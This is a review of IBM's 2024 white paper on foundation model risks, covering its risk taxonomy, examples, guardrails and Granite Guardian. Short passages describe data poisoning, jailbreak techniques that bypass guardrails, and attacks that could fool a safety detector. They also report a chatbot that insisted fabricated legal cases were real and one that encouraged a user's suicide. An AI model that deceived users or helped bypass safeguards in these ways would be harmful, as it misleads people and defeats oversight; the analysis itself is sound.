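# IBM's "Foundation Models: Opportunities, Risks and Mitigations"

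## The paper, its authors and IBM's trust principles

*Foundation models: Opportunities, risks and mitigations* (2024) is an IBM white paper on the ethics of the large, reusable AI models behind chatbots, image generators and coding assistants. IBM, which sells software, cloud computing and consulting to other companies, issued it through its AI Ethics Board, the internal body that reviews the company's uses of AI. IBM presents the paper as its point of view. The paper contains no original experiments, and most of its examples are news stories.

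IBM hopes the paper will help everyone who develops, deploys or uses foundation models, but it is plainly written for companies. The executive summary opens with an IBM survey in which organisations named cybersecurity (57%), privacy (51%) and accuracy (47%) as worries that hold back their investment in generative AI. The risk tables have a column headed "Why is this a concern?", which repeatedly lists fines, reputational harm and disruption to the business. It usually lists harm to other people too, often first. However, the row on using a model solely to harm people lists only the legal and commercial trouble for the business.

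*Foundation Models: Opportunities, Risks and Mitigations* opens with a summary and an introduction, followed by two pages on benefits and sixteen on risks, half of them examples. The principles get one page, the mitigations two, and public policy one. IBM labels each risk traditional, amplified or new, and groups the risks by whether they concern what goes into a model, what comes out, or wider legal and social challenges. *Expanding on ethical considerations of foundation models*, a companion post that IBM published on 22 February 2024, suggests that designers work through the risks while they are still defining a product. They would write down what users will type in, what data the model needs and how much its output can vary, then look for the risks of each.

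### What IBM means by a foundation model

IBM defines a foundation model as an AI model that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks, and says such models are typically large, generative and trained on unlabelled data by self-supervision. Unlabelled data is material, such as photographs or text, that nobody has marked with the right answers. In self-supervision, the training program creates exercises from this data, for instance by hiding part of a sentence and having the model fill the gap.

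One of the paper's examples is software that finds cracks in airport runways. The older method is to collect many photographs, have people label each one as cracked or sound, and train a model for that single task. Looking for a different defect means starting again. IBM Research instead built models that first learn what concrete surfaces and runways look like in general. Engineers can then tune these models to detect cracks or other defects with fewer labeled photographs.

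Because of the word "typically", adaptability is the definition's only strict requirement. The runway model therefore qualifies, even though the tuned version only checks photographs for cracks. But IBM ties its amplified and new risks mainly to the ability to generate content, so those risks are less relevant to a crack detector.

IBM claims five benefits for foundation models. They perform better on hard problems, such as turning satellite data into flood maps, which a model built with NASA does, and predicting the properties of molecules, which MoLFormer-XL does. They raise productivity by taking over routine work, as a coding assistant does. They shorten the time before a project delivers value, because unlabelled data is easier to get in bulk and tuning needs only a little labelled data. They handle many kinds of data, from text and audio to tables and time series. Finally, they spread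 costs. Training one costs much more than training a traditional model, but each further task is cheap to add, and a company that starts from somebody else's pretrained model avoids most of the initial cost. These are reasonable claims for early 2024, though IBM gives no measurements for any of them and takes every named example from its own products and projects.

### Which edition

The English text is dated February 2024 and has a copyright line for 2023 and 2024. The copyright line suggests an earlier edition, but no copy of a 2023 edition has been found. Every detail here comes from the February 2024 text and may not have appeared in an earlier one.

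IBM worked on the text that winter, since its examples include the lawsuit that The New York Times brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 and the US ban on robocalls with AI-generated voices, cited from a February 2024 news report. In the introduction, IBM nevertheless calls the document "the first version" and promises more. Perhaps IBM carried that sentence over from the 2023 text without rechecking it, or perhaps it counts the two texts as one version.

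The translations offer a faint trace of something older. All three that IBM put out in Japanese, Chinese and Korean have the February 2024 date, and all three repeat the "first version" wording, but they don't quite match the English:

- In the Japanese text, IBM's *基盤モデル* (2024), an extra sentence follows the three risk labels. It explains that the sorting is useful because mitigations that help to some extent with traditional and amplified risks already exist.
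- In the Chinese text, IBM's *基础模型* (2024), the row on biased output has two labels, new and amplified. The English has only "new".

A translator is unlikely to have invented the Japanese sentence, so it may be left over from an earlier draft. The double label in the Chinese could be too, or it could be a mistake.

There is no sign of a later edition either. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (2025), a research paper from June, still gives the white paper's date as 2024. IBM's *AI agents* (2025), which came out in March, has the same subtitle, but it covers a different kind of system and has its own version numbering, starting with "version one".

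### The AI Ethics Board

IBM set up the Board in 2019, at first mainly to advise. Ganapini (2021), in *Responsible Use of Technology*, quotes IBM's commitment to a board that would "discuss, advise and guide (eventually govern)" the development and use of AI by IBM and its clients. By the Board's fifth anniversary, its role had shifted to governing. IBM's anniversary report (2024) describes the Board's mission as governance and decision-making, to keep IBM's work on AI and other technologies consistent with the company's values.

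Most of the practical work starts below the Board, in the business units. Each unit has "focal points", employees who are the first to review a proposed use of AI. They ask what kind of data went into the technology, who will use it and where, and whether someone could later put it to a second, harmful use. They deal with what they can inside the unit and send the remaining cases to the Board. The assessment produces a set of guardrails for that use. A Policy Advisory Committee of IBM's most senior leaders sits above the Board, and a looser network of employees promotes AI ethics across the company.

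That is a real procedure, with named roles and a way to escalate cases. Its effect is harder to judge because the anniversary report doesn't give the number of projects the Board has reviewed, altered or stopped. Ganapini offers one piece of outside evidence. She takes IBM's willingness to rethink its facial recognition software as a sign that the company builds its values into its products. She also discloses that she was then collaborating with an IBM team led by one of the Board's two chairs.

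Francesca Rossi, IBM's global leader for AI ethics, and Christina Montgomery, its chief privacy and trust officer, co-chaired the company's AI Ethics Board and are the white paper's executive sponsors. IBM credits 25 other employees as members of the workstream that produced it. They include the researchers Kush Varshney and Michael Hind, and Heather Gentile, who directs product management for watsonx.governance, IBM's commercial software for overseeing AI systems. IBM recommends that software in the paper's pages on mitigation. Including product staff makes sense for a company that wants its ethics to reach its products, but it also means that someone responsible for the software helped produce the paper that recommends it.

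IBM has since renamed the AI Ethics Board the IBM Responsible Technology Board. A web article on the same anniversary gives the new name but doesn't date the change. The anniversary report of November 2024 still uses the old name throughout, so the change probably came later. The companion post now has the new name in its byline and the old one in its text. IBM's current page about responsible technology says the Board's remit covers AI and emerging technologies such as quantum computing. The 2024 mission statement already mentioned "other technologies", so the new name mostly reflects work the Board was already responsible for. Rossi is still a co-chair, and Betsy Greytok, another member of the white paper's workstream, has replaced Montgomery.

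### The principles and the pillars

IBM's ethics rests on two short lists. The Principles for Trust and Transparency, which IBM announced in 2018, are commitments about the purpose of AI, the ownership of data, and transparency. The first holds that the purpose of AI is to augment human intelligence. IBM now calls the list "Principles of Trust" and words it more broadly:

1. The purpose of technology is to augment human capabilities. It should extend what people can do and free them for more valuable tasks.
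2. Technology should rest on responsible data governance, which means responsible collection, sharing and use of data.
3. Technology should be open and transparent. Developers should welcome feedback from many parties and make information available about how a system came about, how it works inside and how people use it.

The second item has moved furthest. A commitment about who owns data has become one about how carefully people handle it.

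The Pillars are the properties that a trustworthy AI system should have. Ganapini's 2021 account and IBM's anniversary report of November 2024 list the same five, so those five applied when the white paper came out. IBM has since cut them to four.

| Pillar when the paper appeared | What it asked for, and the IBM tool for it, as Ganapini describes them | What has become of it, in IBM's current wording |
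|---|---|---|
| Explainability | Make the reasons for a decision available when AI played a part in it (AI Explainability 360) | No longer a pillar; explanations now come under transparency |
| Fairness | Detect bias and avoid unequal treatment (AI Fairness 360) | "Fairness and Human Value Alignment", which also covers hateful content and harmful actions |
| Robustness | Withstand deliberate attacks (Adversarial Robustness 360) | Also covers accuracy and the unpredictable behaviour of other AI systems |
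| Transparency | Document the key facts about a model (AI FactSheets 360, Uncertainty Quantification 360) | Also asks for explanations, and for notice to users that they are dealing with an AI system |
| Privacy | Collect only necessary data and give consumers control over its use (no tool named) | Also covers generated content, copyright and other intellectual property |

Next to the four pillars IBM now lists three "Impact Dimensions": human agency, societal wellbeing and environmental sustainability.

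The white paper says very little about any of this. Its section on principles, pillars and governance is a single paragraph of five sentences on page 24, after all the risks. IBM calls the Principles and Pillars "the foundation for IBM's AI ethics initiatives" and spends the rest of the paragraph on the Board and the prospect that both lists will evolve. It doesn't state any of the principles or name any of the pillars as such, so the reader has to follow links to other pages to find them.

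IBM also does not reason from the lists to the risks. The principle that AI should augment human intelligence bears directly on at least two risks in the tables, job losses from automation and people trusting a model's advice too much, but IBM does not connect it to either. IBM does not connect the lists to the mitigations either. Under "Ethics by Design", it describes embedding "tech ethics principles" in products without saying which ones. According to IBM's anniversary report, the Board attempted this kind of work in a separate white paper, *Augmenting Human Intelligence*, which turns the first principle into case studies, best practices and performance indicators.

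The paper reflects the pillars in one place, its list of risk groups. Five of the fifteen groups are named fairness, robustness, transparency, privacy and explainability, which were all of IBM's pillars at the time. The match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, but IBM doesn't mention it. The other ten groups, which include intellectual property, misuse, value alignment and societal impact, don't correspond to any pillar.

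IBM has since found a place for some of those unmatched risks. Value alignment is now half of a pillar's name, and intellectual property comes under privacy. Human agency and the environment, two entries in the paper's societal group, are now impact dimensions. IBM doesn't say why it redrew the lists, but the order of events suggests that the catalogue of risks shaped the principles more than the reverse.

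## Traditional, amplified and new risks

IBM labels each of the 49 risks it lists as traditional, amplified or new. Traditional risks are known from earlier forms of AI. Amplified risks are also known, but the intrinsic characteristics of foundation models intensify them, "most notably their inherent generative capabilities". New risks are emerging risks intrinsic to foundation models and their ability to generate content.

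IBM labels a risk "new" if people didn't know it from earlier AI. A known risk is "amplified" if foundation models make it worse, and "traditional" if they don't. IBM doesn't state that last condition, so its definition of "traditional", read literally, also covers every amplified risk. But each risk in the English tables has a single label, so IBM presumably means "known, and not much worse than before".

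### Input, output and challenges

IBM also sorts the same risks by where they arise. Input risks come from the content that goes into a model. During training and tuning, when developers build or adapt the model, most of these risks concern whether the data is biased, where it came from, and whether the law allows its use. During inference, when people use the finished model, the input is the prompt a user types, and the risks include employees pasting in company secrets and attackers writing prompts that get around the model's restrictions.

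Output risks concern what the model generates and what people do with it. Challenges are wider legal, governance and social problems, such as who owns a generated picture, who is responsible for a model's mistakes, and how much water and energy the models use.

The February 2024 tables contain these numbers of risks:

| Where the risk arises | Traditional | Amplified | New | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
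| Input: training and tuning | 6 | 7 | 1 | 14 |
| Input: inference | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Input, both phases | 6 | 8 | 5 | 19 |
| Output | 1 | 4 | 12 | 17 |
| Challenges | 1 | 6 | 6 | 13 |
| All | 8 | 18 | 23 | 49 |

More than half of the new risks concern output, largely because IBM defines new risks as those tied to generation. The runway crack detector, for example, can be wrong, but it doesn't generate text, so it can't produce insults, fabricated court cases or copies of novels.

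Natesan Ramamurthy's IBM Research slides, *Foundation Models and their Use in Software Systems*, separate risks by task. The older risks occur when a language model does classical work such as prediction and classification, and they have well-defined metrics and defences. The new ones occur in generative tasks and did not yet have either when the slides were written.

The input risks are split just as unevenly, since four of the five inference risks are new but only one of the fourteen training and tuning risks is. That one, retraining a model on output from applications built on it, also depends on generation. So the new risks come mostly from open-ended prompts and replies, and much less from the data that developers collect beforehand.

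Sorting by stage suits a development team, which can check the risks of each stage when it reaches that stage. It is less convenient for a privacy lawyer, because four of the six privacy risks are under training and tuning, one is under inference and one is under output. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) makes the same criticism of IBM's AI Risk Atlas, the online catalogue that grew out of the paper and also sorts by stage. Regulators organise their rules by type of harm, so matching the Atlas to those rules takes extra work.

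### One risk of each kind

Data poisoning is a traditional risk in which an attacker or a malicious insider adds corrupted, false or misleading samples to the training data. The model becomes sensitive to a pattern the attacker chose and produces the output the attacker wants. IBM gives no example, but calls this a security risk and lists the usual legal, operational and reputational consequences for the business.

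Poisoning was a known risk before foundation models, and IBM's page on its Pillars already names poisoned training data as a threat to robustness. But foundation models may change the risk, because companies reuse one model for many tasks and a poisoned model could carry its fault into all of them. By IBM's definition, that sounds more like an amplified risk than a traditional one.

IBM classes data bias as an amplified risk. The term covers historical, representational and societal biases in the training data, which can lead a model to produce output that misrepresents or discriminates against some groups. IBM's example is a 2022 *Forbes* article on health care. If the data includes few minority patients, or records care that was already unequal, AI can widen the gap. The example illustrates data bias well, but it concerns medical AI in general, so it doesn't show that foundation models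 have made the problem worse. IBM could have supported the label by arguing that many applications may now be built on one skewed model, but it doesn't make that argument.

Hallucination, the generation of false content, is a new risk. An older model might have wrongly predicted the outcome of a court case, but it could not have written fake precedents. The concern is that users believe the false content and copy it into other documents, where it misleads more people. IBM's example fits both the definition and the concern. A lawyer used ChatGPT for research on an aviation injury claim and cited cases that it had made up. When he asked whether the cases were fake, the chatbot answered that they were real and that he could find them in the standard legal databases. He didn't check, and the court sanctioned him.

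### Hard cases

The tables class data bias as an amplified risk, output bias as a new one and decision bias as a traditional one. Each label makes some sense on its own. Unfair decisions about loans or jobs were a familiar problem with earlier AI. Output bias, as IBM defines it, concerns generated content that misrepresents people, as when the Lensa app turned users' photographs into sexualised avatars.

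The labels are hard to reconcile, though. Biased data leads to biased output, and people make biased decisions when they rely on that output. If foundation models make the data problem worse, it is unclear why the decisions would be no worse than before.

"New" is also too strong a label for output bias, and the double label in the Chinese translation is more accurate. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers used Word2Vec, a much simpler model that represents words as numbers, to build a program that completes analogies. The program completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". This generated content unfairly represents a group, and it came from an earlier form of AI.

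IBM also gives disinformation two labels. "Spreading disinformation" is a new output risk, while "impact on human agency", which IBM defines as misinformation and disinformation generated by foundation models, is an amplified challenge. Even if IBM means to separate the act from its effect on society, that wouldn't explain why only the act is new. Robocalls in a candidate's faked voice illustrate spreading disinformation, which is labelled new, yet robocalls in the US president's faked voice illustrate "nonconsensual use", which is labelled amplified. "Amplified" seems right for all three risks, because IBM's concern under human agency is that AI may make it simpler for bad actors to produce manipulative content, which is an old problem getting worse.

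IBM classifies toxic output (hateful, abusive, profane or obscene content) as a new risk, but Microsoft had this problem in 2016 with Tay, an experimental chatbot on Twitter. *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reported that, two days after the launch, the company's head of research apologised for Tay's "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets".

Tay was an earlier form of AI, so under IBM's definition the risk was already known. IBM could answer that Tay generated text, so it had more in common with ChatGPT than with a model that scores loan applications. But "new" would then mean new to companies that had only used AI for predictions, which is a useful category but not the one IBM defined. Natesan Ramamurthy also puts toxicity among the new risks, arguing that generative tasks lack good metrics and defences. The claim about metrics is a little too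 strong here, because the slides list IBM's own detector for hateful and profane text.

Some minor classifications are also questionable. The white paper lists "unreliable attribution of sources" as a new risk and "source attribution" as an amplified one, though both concern working out where a model's output came from. It also lists evasion attacks, in which someone subtly alters the input to make the model err, as amplified, while Natesan Ramamurthy counts them among the risks that are the same as in traditional data science.

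The label "new" fits several risks besides hallucination. Prompt injection and jailbreaking require a model that takes instructions in ordinary language, and retraining on generated output requires a supply of that output. Who owns AI-generated work was a minor legal question until people could produce such work in bulk. The label "traditional" fits the legal limits on moving data between countries, because they apply to any kind of model.

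The boundary between amplified and new risks is the weak one. Moving only output bias, spreading disinformation and toxic output from new to amplified would leave 20 new risks and 21 amplified ones, so the largest group in IBM's list would be old problems that foundation models have made worse.

### The examples

Of the 49 risks, 28 have an example. IBM took most of the examples from the press and says they are for illustration only, which is reasonable for an introductory paper. A few illustrate something other than the risk they are listed under.

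The clearest mismatch between a risk and its example is the ChatGPT leak of March 2023. IBM cites it as an example of "exposing personal information", defined as a model revealing personal data from its training data or a prompt in its output. But the model didn't generate any of the leaked data. According to OpenAI, the fault was in redis-py, an open-source library that ChatGPT's servers used to fetch user information from temporary storage. The servers shared a pool of connections. If a request was canceled at the wrong moment, its reply stayed in the connection, and the next, unrelated request could receive it. Some users therefore saw the titles of other people's chats. The bug may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active in a nine-hour window.

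Any website with accounts could have had this bug. IBM's summary calls it a bug, which makes it harder to understand why the table includes it. The incident is not evidence that models reveal personal data from their training, though they may well do so.

The example for decision bias is *Gender Shades*, a study that tested one of IBM's own products. Buolamwini and Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, chosen to balance skin types and sexes. They used the photographs to test three commercial systems that classify faces as male or female, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. All three were least accurate on darker-skinned women.

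| System | Error on darker-skinned women | Error on lighter-skinned women | Error on lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

IBM names itself among the companies tested and gives the worst error rate as "up to 35%", but doesn't mention that this rate was its own. It also lists Amazon, which wasn't in the study, instead of Face++. It says the error rate for lighter-skinned people was no more than 1%, which is true only of the men. The mistakes may have come from the *TIME* article that IBM cites instead of the study.

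*Gender Shades* also does not fit the risk table's description of decision bias well, which covers decisions that a human makes using a model's output. It better fits the wording on the examples page, where the decisions are the model's own. Buolamwini and Gebru measured how often the systems were wrong, and no person decided anything based on the results.

IBM puts another example under the wrong heading. A Belgian man died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot that encouraged him to end his life. IBM lists the case under "toxicity", which it defines as a person using a model to generate hateful or obscene content. Nothing in IBM's account suggests he was trying to do that. The case belongs with the risks of what a model produces unprompted, such as toxic output, or with dangerous advice, for which IBM gives no example.

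The best evidence in the set is a research paper by Neil Perry and colleagues at Stanford, which found that programmers who used AI assistants tended to write code with more bugs, yet believed that their code was more secure. IBM uses it as an example of harmful code generation. It would illustrate over-reliance on AI equally well, and IBM gives no example of that risk.

### The risk groups and the Pillars

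The five risk groups named after Pillars contain only 15 of the 49 risks: six under privacy, three each under fairness and robustness, two under transparency and one under explainability.

Five of the eight traditional risks are in a group named after one of IBM's Pillars, but only four of the 23 new risks are. IBM wrote the Pillars for older AI, and they still cover the older risks reasonably well.

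The Pillars describe properties of a system, but many of the remaining risks don't depend on a fault in the system. A fair, robust and well-documented image generator can still make a deepfake, which IBM puts under misuse. The intellectual property group covers other people's rights in what goes into a model or comes out of it. The seven societal impact risks concern job losses, the treatment of people who label data, cultural diversity, human agency, two effects on education, and the environment. Most of these come from many organisations using AI at once, so a company could not find them by inspecting its own system.

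Value alignment is a less obvious addition. AI safety researchers usually use the term to mean getting a system to pursue the goals people intend. The risks IBM groups under it are poor data curation, retraining on bad output, hallucination, toxic output and dangerous advice, which are mostly quality control problems.

### What the classification leaves out

IBM gives no likelihood or severity for any risk, and no threshold at which a company should refuse to go ahead. The labels don't supply this information, because they only describe a risk's history. For example, a chatbot swearing and a person using a model solely to hurt people are both labelled "new".

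Ranking such risks is possible but laborious. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, which collects expert judgements over several rounds. Experts judged how severe each of 24 risks would be over five years, on a single scale designed to cover physical, financial, psychological and societal harm. All 272 experts also chose up to three risks that concerned them most. For *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), researchers first tried to reconcile the many existing taxonomies, then gave up on a universal one and worked on thresholds for intolerable risk instead.

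OpenAI's safety framework makes roughly the same distinction as IBM between amplified and new risks, but only for severe harms. As *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes it, a "High" capability significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, while a "Critical" one brings a meaningful risk of a new route with no ready precedent. The same evaluation found very little detail on how OpenAI works out severity and probability, so setting thresholds doesn't settle the matter either.

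Another complaint is that IBM focuses too much on harm to business. Of the 49 "Why is this a concern?" texts, 35 mention fines, other legal trouble or harm to reputation. For prompt-based attacks, the only concerns listed are these and disruption to operations, though a jailbroken model can also hurt people outside the company. But the texts for six of the seven societal risks don't mention harm to business.

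The most serious omission is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reviews earlier overviews of catastrophic risk, several of which list loss of control or "rogue AI" separately. IBM's paper doesn't list this risk, even under value alignment.

IBM's paper covers deliberate harm in one line, "dangerous use", defined as using a model with the sole intention of harming people. Read strictly, this definition leaves out a ransomware gang, whose main intention is to make money. The same line now has to cover models like the two in the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which broke into a well-defended simulated company network without human help when their safeguards were off.

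IBM's best reply is that its aim was more modest. In the executive summary, IBM calls awareness of risks and mitigations "the first crucial step", and the paper's readers are mostly companies deciding whether and how to use AI. In *AI Risk Atlas*, Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues (2025) describe how companies use the follow-up catalogue as a starting point for conversation. A company decides which of the listed risks apply to its planned use, plans a mitigation for those, and can record why it set the others aside.

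This answers much of the complaint about severity. Hallucination is a nuisance in a tool that suggests product names but a serious danger in one that suggests drug doses, so a single score for all uses would mislead. It also explains the discussion of fines, which may keep compliance departments reading. It is a weaker answer on loss of control, because a company that starts from the list is unlikely to discuss a risk that isn't on it.

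## The mitigations IBM proposes

In its two pages of advice on mitigating risks, IBM recommends some of its own software, names three methods for reducing bias, and describes nine "additional" guardrails in a few sentences each. IBM doesn't say which guardrail suits which risk, so readers have to work that out from the descriptions.

### The nine guardrails

Only one of the nine mitigations acts on the training data. IBM is developing filters that remove hateful language, biased language and profanity before training. A model trained on less of this language should produce less of it, so filtering mainly helps with toxic output and output bias. It helps less with data bias in general, because a filter can't add missing data, such as the patients absent from the records in IBM's health care example.

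In domain adaptation, developers train a model for one field or industry so that its output is more relevant there. This could reduce dangerous advice, some hallucination, and what IBM calls improper usage, which means using a model for something its makers didn't design it for. However, a model tuned for insurance can still invent a policy clause, and the tuning may make the invented clause sound more expert.

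For documentation, IBM proposes factsheets, standard templates in which developers record details of the data and the model, its purpose, and its potential uses and harms. Factsheets address the transparency risks and help with accountability. They also help anyone considering the model, though they don't change the model itself. For example, a team that wanted to try the runway crack detector on bridges could look up which surfaces it was trained on.

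Human oversight means that people review the output of a model in use, correct errors and biases, and give feedback on quality. In principle this covers almost everything a model can get wrong, including hallucination, biased or toxic output and harmful code, but nobody can read every reply of a chatbot that serves thousands of customers. A company therefore has to decide which outputs matter enough to check.

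The other five guardrails act on the organisation:

- **AI ethics review** assesses a project's capabilities, limitations and risks. IBM's own version is the process that its AI Ethics Board runs. A review with the power to stop a project can address any risk that the reviewers think of, including dangerous use.
- **Ethics by Design** is a framework for building ethics into the development of all technology, AI included. It could catch problems such as failing to tell users that they are talking to a machine.
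- **Enterprise Design Thinking** is IBM's set of design methods, which help clients define ethical behaviour while they design a system. It could reduce much the same risks as Ethics by Design, and improper usage too.
- **Consulting** means hiring IBM to help build a culture of safe AI use, make tools that look inside opaque algorithms, and put data governance into company strategy. The risks it most plainly addresses are unexplainable output and the misuse of data.
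- **Team diversity** means having people with varied perspectives and experiences build and train the models. IBM says this improves accuracy and reduces harm to groups that less diverse teams might overlook, so it bears on bias and on cultural diversity. IBM cites no evidence for the claim.

Two of these five are IBM services, and just before the list IBM promotes its watsonx platform and Watson OpenScale, a tool for monitoring models in use. Although the two pages are partly promotional, the list fits IBM's argument that responsible AI needs investment in culture and processes as well as tools, since five of its nine entries are organisational. Some companies will need outside help to change their culture. But hiring a consultant reduces risk only if the company then changes something, and IBM doesn't describe those changes in enough detail for a company to make them on its own.

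IBM has since cut back its own diversity programmes. HR Brew's *IBM reverses course on decades of DEI efforts* (2025) reported that the company would no longer have a diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) department and had abolished a Diversity Council dating from the 1990s. IBM reportedly attributed the changes to legal factors and the "inherent tensions of practicing inclusion" when it told employees.

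In April 2026 IBM paid $17 million to settle US government allegations that it had discriminated by race and sex, for instance by tying bonuses to demographic targets. IBM denied acting unlawfully, according to The Star's *IBM to pay $17 million to settle US government probe over DEI* (2026). The US Department of Justice's *IBM Pays $17 Million to Resolve Allegations of Discrimination* notes that there was no finding of liability and that IBM had ended or modified various programmes. IBM has therefore given up some of its means of following its own guardrail on team diversity, though neither source shows whether the teams that build its models have become less diverse.

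### Three methods for reducing bias

The three methods IBM names for reducing bias all try to make an existing model fairer without retraining it from scratch, which would be very expensive for a foundation model. All three date from 2022 and are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers tested them on models that were already small by early 2024 standards.

FairIJ looks for the training examples that do most to make a model unfair. Sattigeri, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife*, first choose a measure of unfairness, such as the gap between the shares of men and women whom a model predicts to have high incomes. They then estimate how much each training example adds to that gap. Finally they adjust the model's parameters to approximate a model that never saw the worst examples:

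$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{fair}} = \hat{\theta} + \sum_{m \in D_-} H^{-1} g_m$$

Here $\hat{\theta}$ is the trained parameters and $D_-$ is the set of harmful examples. The gradient $g_m$ gives the direction in which example $m$ pushes the parameters, and the matrix $H$ describes how sharply the model's error curves around $\hat{\theta}$. On a standard dataset for predicting income, the method reduced the gap between the sexes from 0.18 to 0.01. But it needs the original training data, which a company that licenses somebody else's model often won't have.

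Equi-tuning makes a model treat groups alike by averaging. Basu, Sattigeri and colleagues (2022), in *Equi-Tuning*, replace the original model $M$ with

$$M_G(x) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} g^{-1} M(gx)$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $G$ is a set of word swaps. In the simplest case $G$ has two members: one leaves the text alone, and the other exchanges "man" with "woman" and "he" with "she". The model runs on each version of the prompt, the program reverses the swap in each output, and the results are averaged.

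In an invented example, a model gives "doctor" a 6% chance of being the next word after "the man worked as a" and a 2% chance after "the woman worked as a". The swap doesn't change the word "doctor", so equi-tuning averages the two chances, and the result is 4% for both prompts.

Basu and colleagues tried this on the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Scores from a program that rates how favourably a text describes people differed less between men and women, Black and white people, and gay and straight people than they did with the original model. Some of the remaining difference came from the rating program, which could score a sentence differently when "gay" replaced "straight". The main limitation is that somebody has to write the list of swaps, so a prompt that signals gender through a name such as "John" gets no correction unless the name is on the list.

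FairReprogram leaves the model unchanged and adds a fixed "trigger" to its input, such as a few extra words after a comment or a border around a photograph. In *Fairness Reprogramming*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) optimise the trigger so that the model's answers stay accurate but reveal as little as possible about a person's group.

The trigger adds a false demographic clue that outweighs the real ones. For a model that rates how toxic comments are, one trigger was the phrase "paul long course parish body", which a separate classifier judged to be Christian with 98% confidence. Adding it to a harmless comment about Muslims halved the comment's toxicity score. In a test on predicting hair colour from photographs of celebrities, the method scored 10.5% lower on one measure of bias and 36.5% lower on another than a method that retrains the model, with similar accuracy.

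FairIJ and FairReprogram deal with classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. They suit decision bias, and only Equi-tuning deals with bias in generated text.

### Testing the list on four risks

IBM reports no measure of how well any of the nine guardrails works. A reader can still take a few risks from the tables and ask what a company following the list would do about them.

**Hallucination** is the best covered of the four. IBM proposes human review to catch inaccurate content, and domain adaptation, which may help a little. But human review failed in IBM's own example, where the lawyer checked the fake cases by asking the chatbot about them. IBM's advice would be better if it told reviewers to use an independent source. IBM also leaves out retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system first looks up relevant documents and the model answers from them, although developers were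 already using it widely by early 2024.

IBM lists no specific defence against **prompt-based attacks**. It doesn't mention screening prompts, limiting the data and tools that a model can reach, or hiring people to attack the model before release. The omission is worse given IBM's own example, in which researchers had found an automated way to get around models' guardrails, and methods they developed on open models also worked on closed ones. An ethics review might well raise the problem, but the paper gives reviewers no specific defence to recommend.

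IBM's mitigations only partly address **copyright infringement**. Its filters look for hate, bias and profanity, so they can let through a copyrighted novel that contains none of them. A factsheet can record where the data came from, which helps a buyer judge the legal risk. A human reviewer would have to recognise the copied passage, which is nearly impossible with a few lines of somebody else's code.

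The guardrails barely address **job loss**. IBM says that people might lose their jobs "if they are not reskilled", but none of its guardrails mentions reskilling. A design team or ethics reviewers could choose a tool that assists staff over one that replaces them, as IBM's first principle implies. A single company can't do much about unemployment across an economy, but it can retrain its own workers, and IBM should have included that in its list.

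The list is therefore strongest on faults that a person can spot in a model's output, and weak on attacks and on harms caused by systems that work as intended.

### What IBM has done since

Granite Guardian, which IBM first released in 2024, fills part of the gap on attacks and hallucination. This separate model checks whether another model's prompts or replies meet a given criterion, such as "contains profanity". According to *Granite Guardian* (2024), the original version could flag social bias, violence, sexual content, unethical behaviour and jailbreaking. It could also check whether an answer stuck to the documents a system had retrieved. IBM now also lets users write their own criteria.

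The latest published results are for version 4.1, from April 2026. Ollama, a service for running open models, lists them beside those of version 3.3:

| What Guardian has to judge | Measure | Version 3.3 | Version 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether content is harmful, on unfamiliar data | F1 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Whether a model has made up details when calling other software | Balanced accuracy | 0.74 | 0.79 |
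| Whether a reply obeys several instructions at once | Balanced accuracy | 0.458 | 0.844 |

F1 combines how many harmful items a detector finds with how often the items it flags are actually harmful. Balanced accuracy gives good and bad cases equal weight, so guessing scores 0.5. By far the largest gain is in judging whether replies follow instructions, which is useful but has little to do with safety. The score for harmful content fell slightly. On hallucination in answers based on retrieved documents, version 4.1 scores 0.76, so it still gets about a quarter of cases wrong.

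IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reported that earlier versions of Guardian held six of the top ten places on GuardBench, a benchmark created by researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. According to the 2024 paper, however, adversarial attacks on Guardian itself may lead to unsafe results. An attacker may therefore be able to fool both Guardian and the model it protects.

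IBM says version 4.1 detects key risks from its AI Risk Atlas. This ties a specific tool to specific risks, which the white paper never did. A detector can't address job loss, and IBM's descriptions of this one don't mention copyright.

IBM has also become unusually open about its models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their main model, from training data and energy use to risks and usage policies. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's three editions. The average was about 41, and xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each.

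The model assessed was Granite 3.3, and Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists IBM among the seven companies that submitted their own reports. The index team wrote the reports for the other six. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher, so part of IBM's lead reflects effort spent on the index. That effort still makes more information public, and IBM met six indicators that no other company did.

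Two of the indicators cover how a developer's mitigations map onto its list of risks and how well those mitigations work, both of which are missing from the white paper. With a score of 95, IBM is unlikely to have failed both indicators. But the index measures disclosure, so a company can earn a point by publishing a poor result.

### IBM's position on regulation

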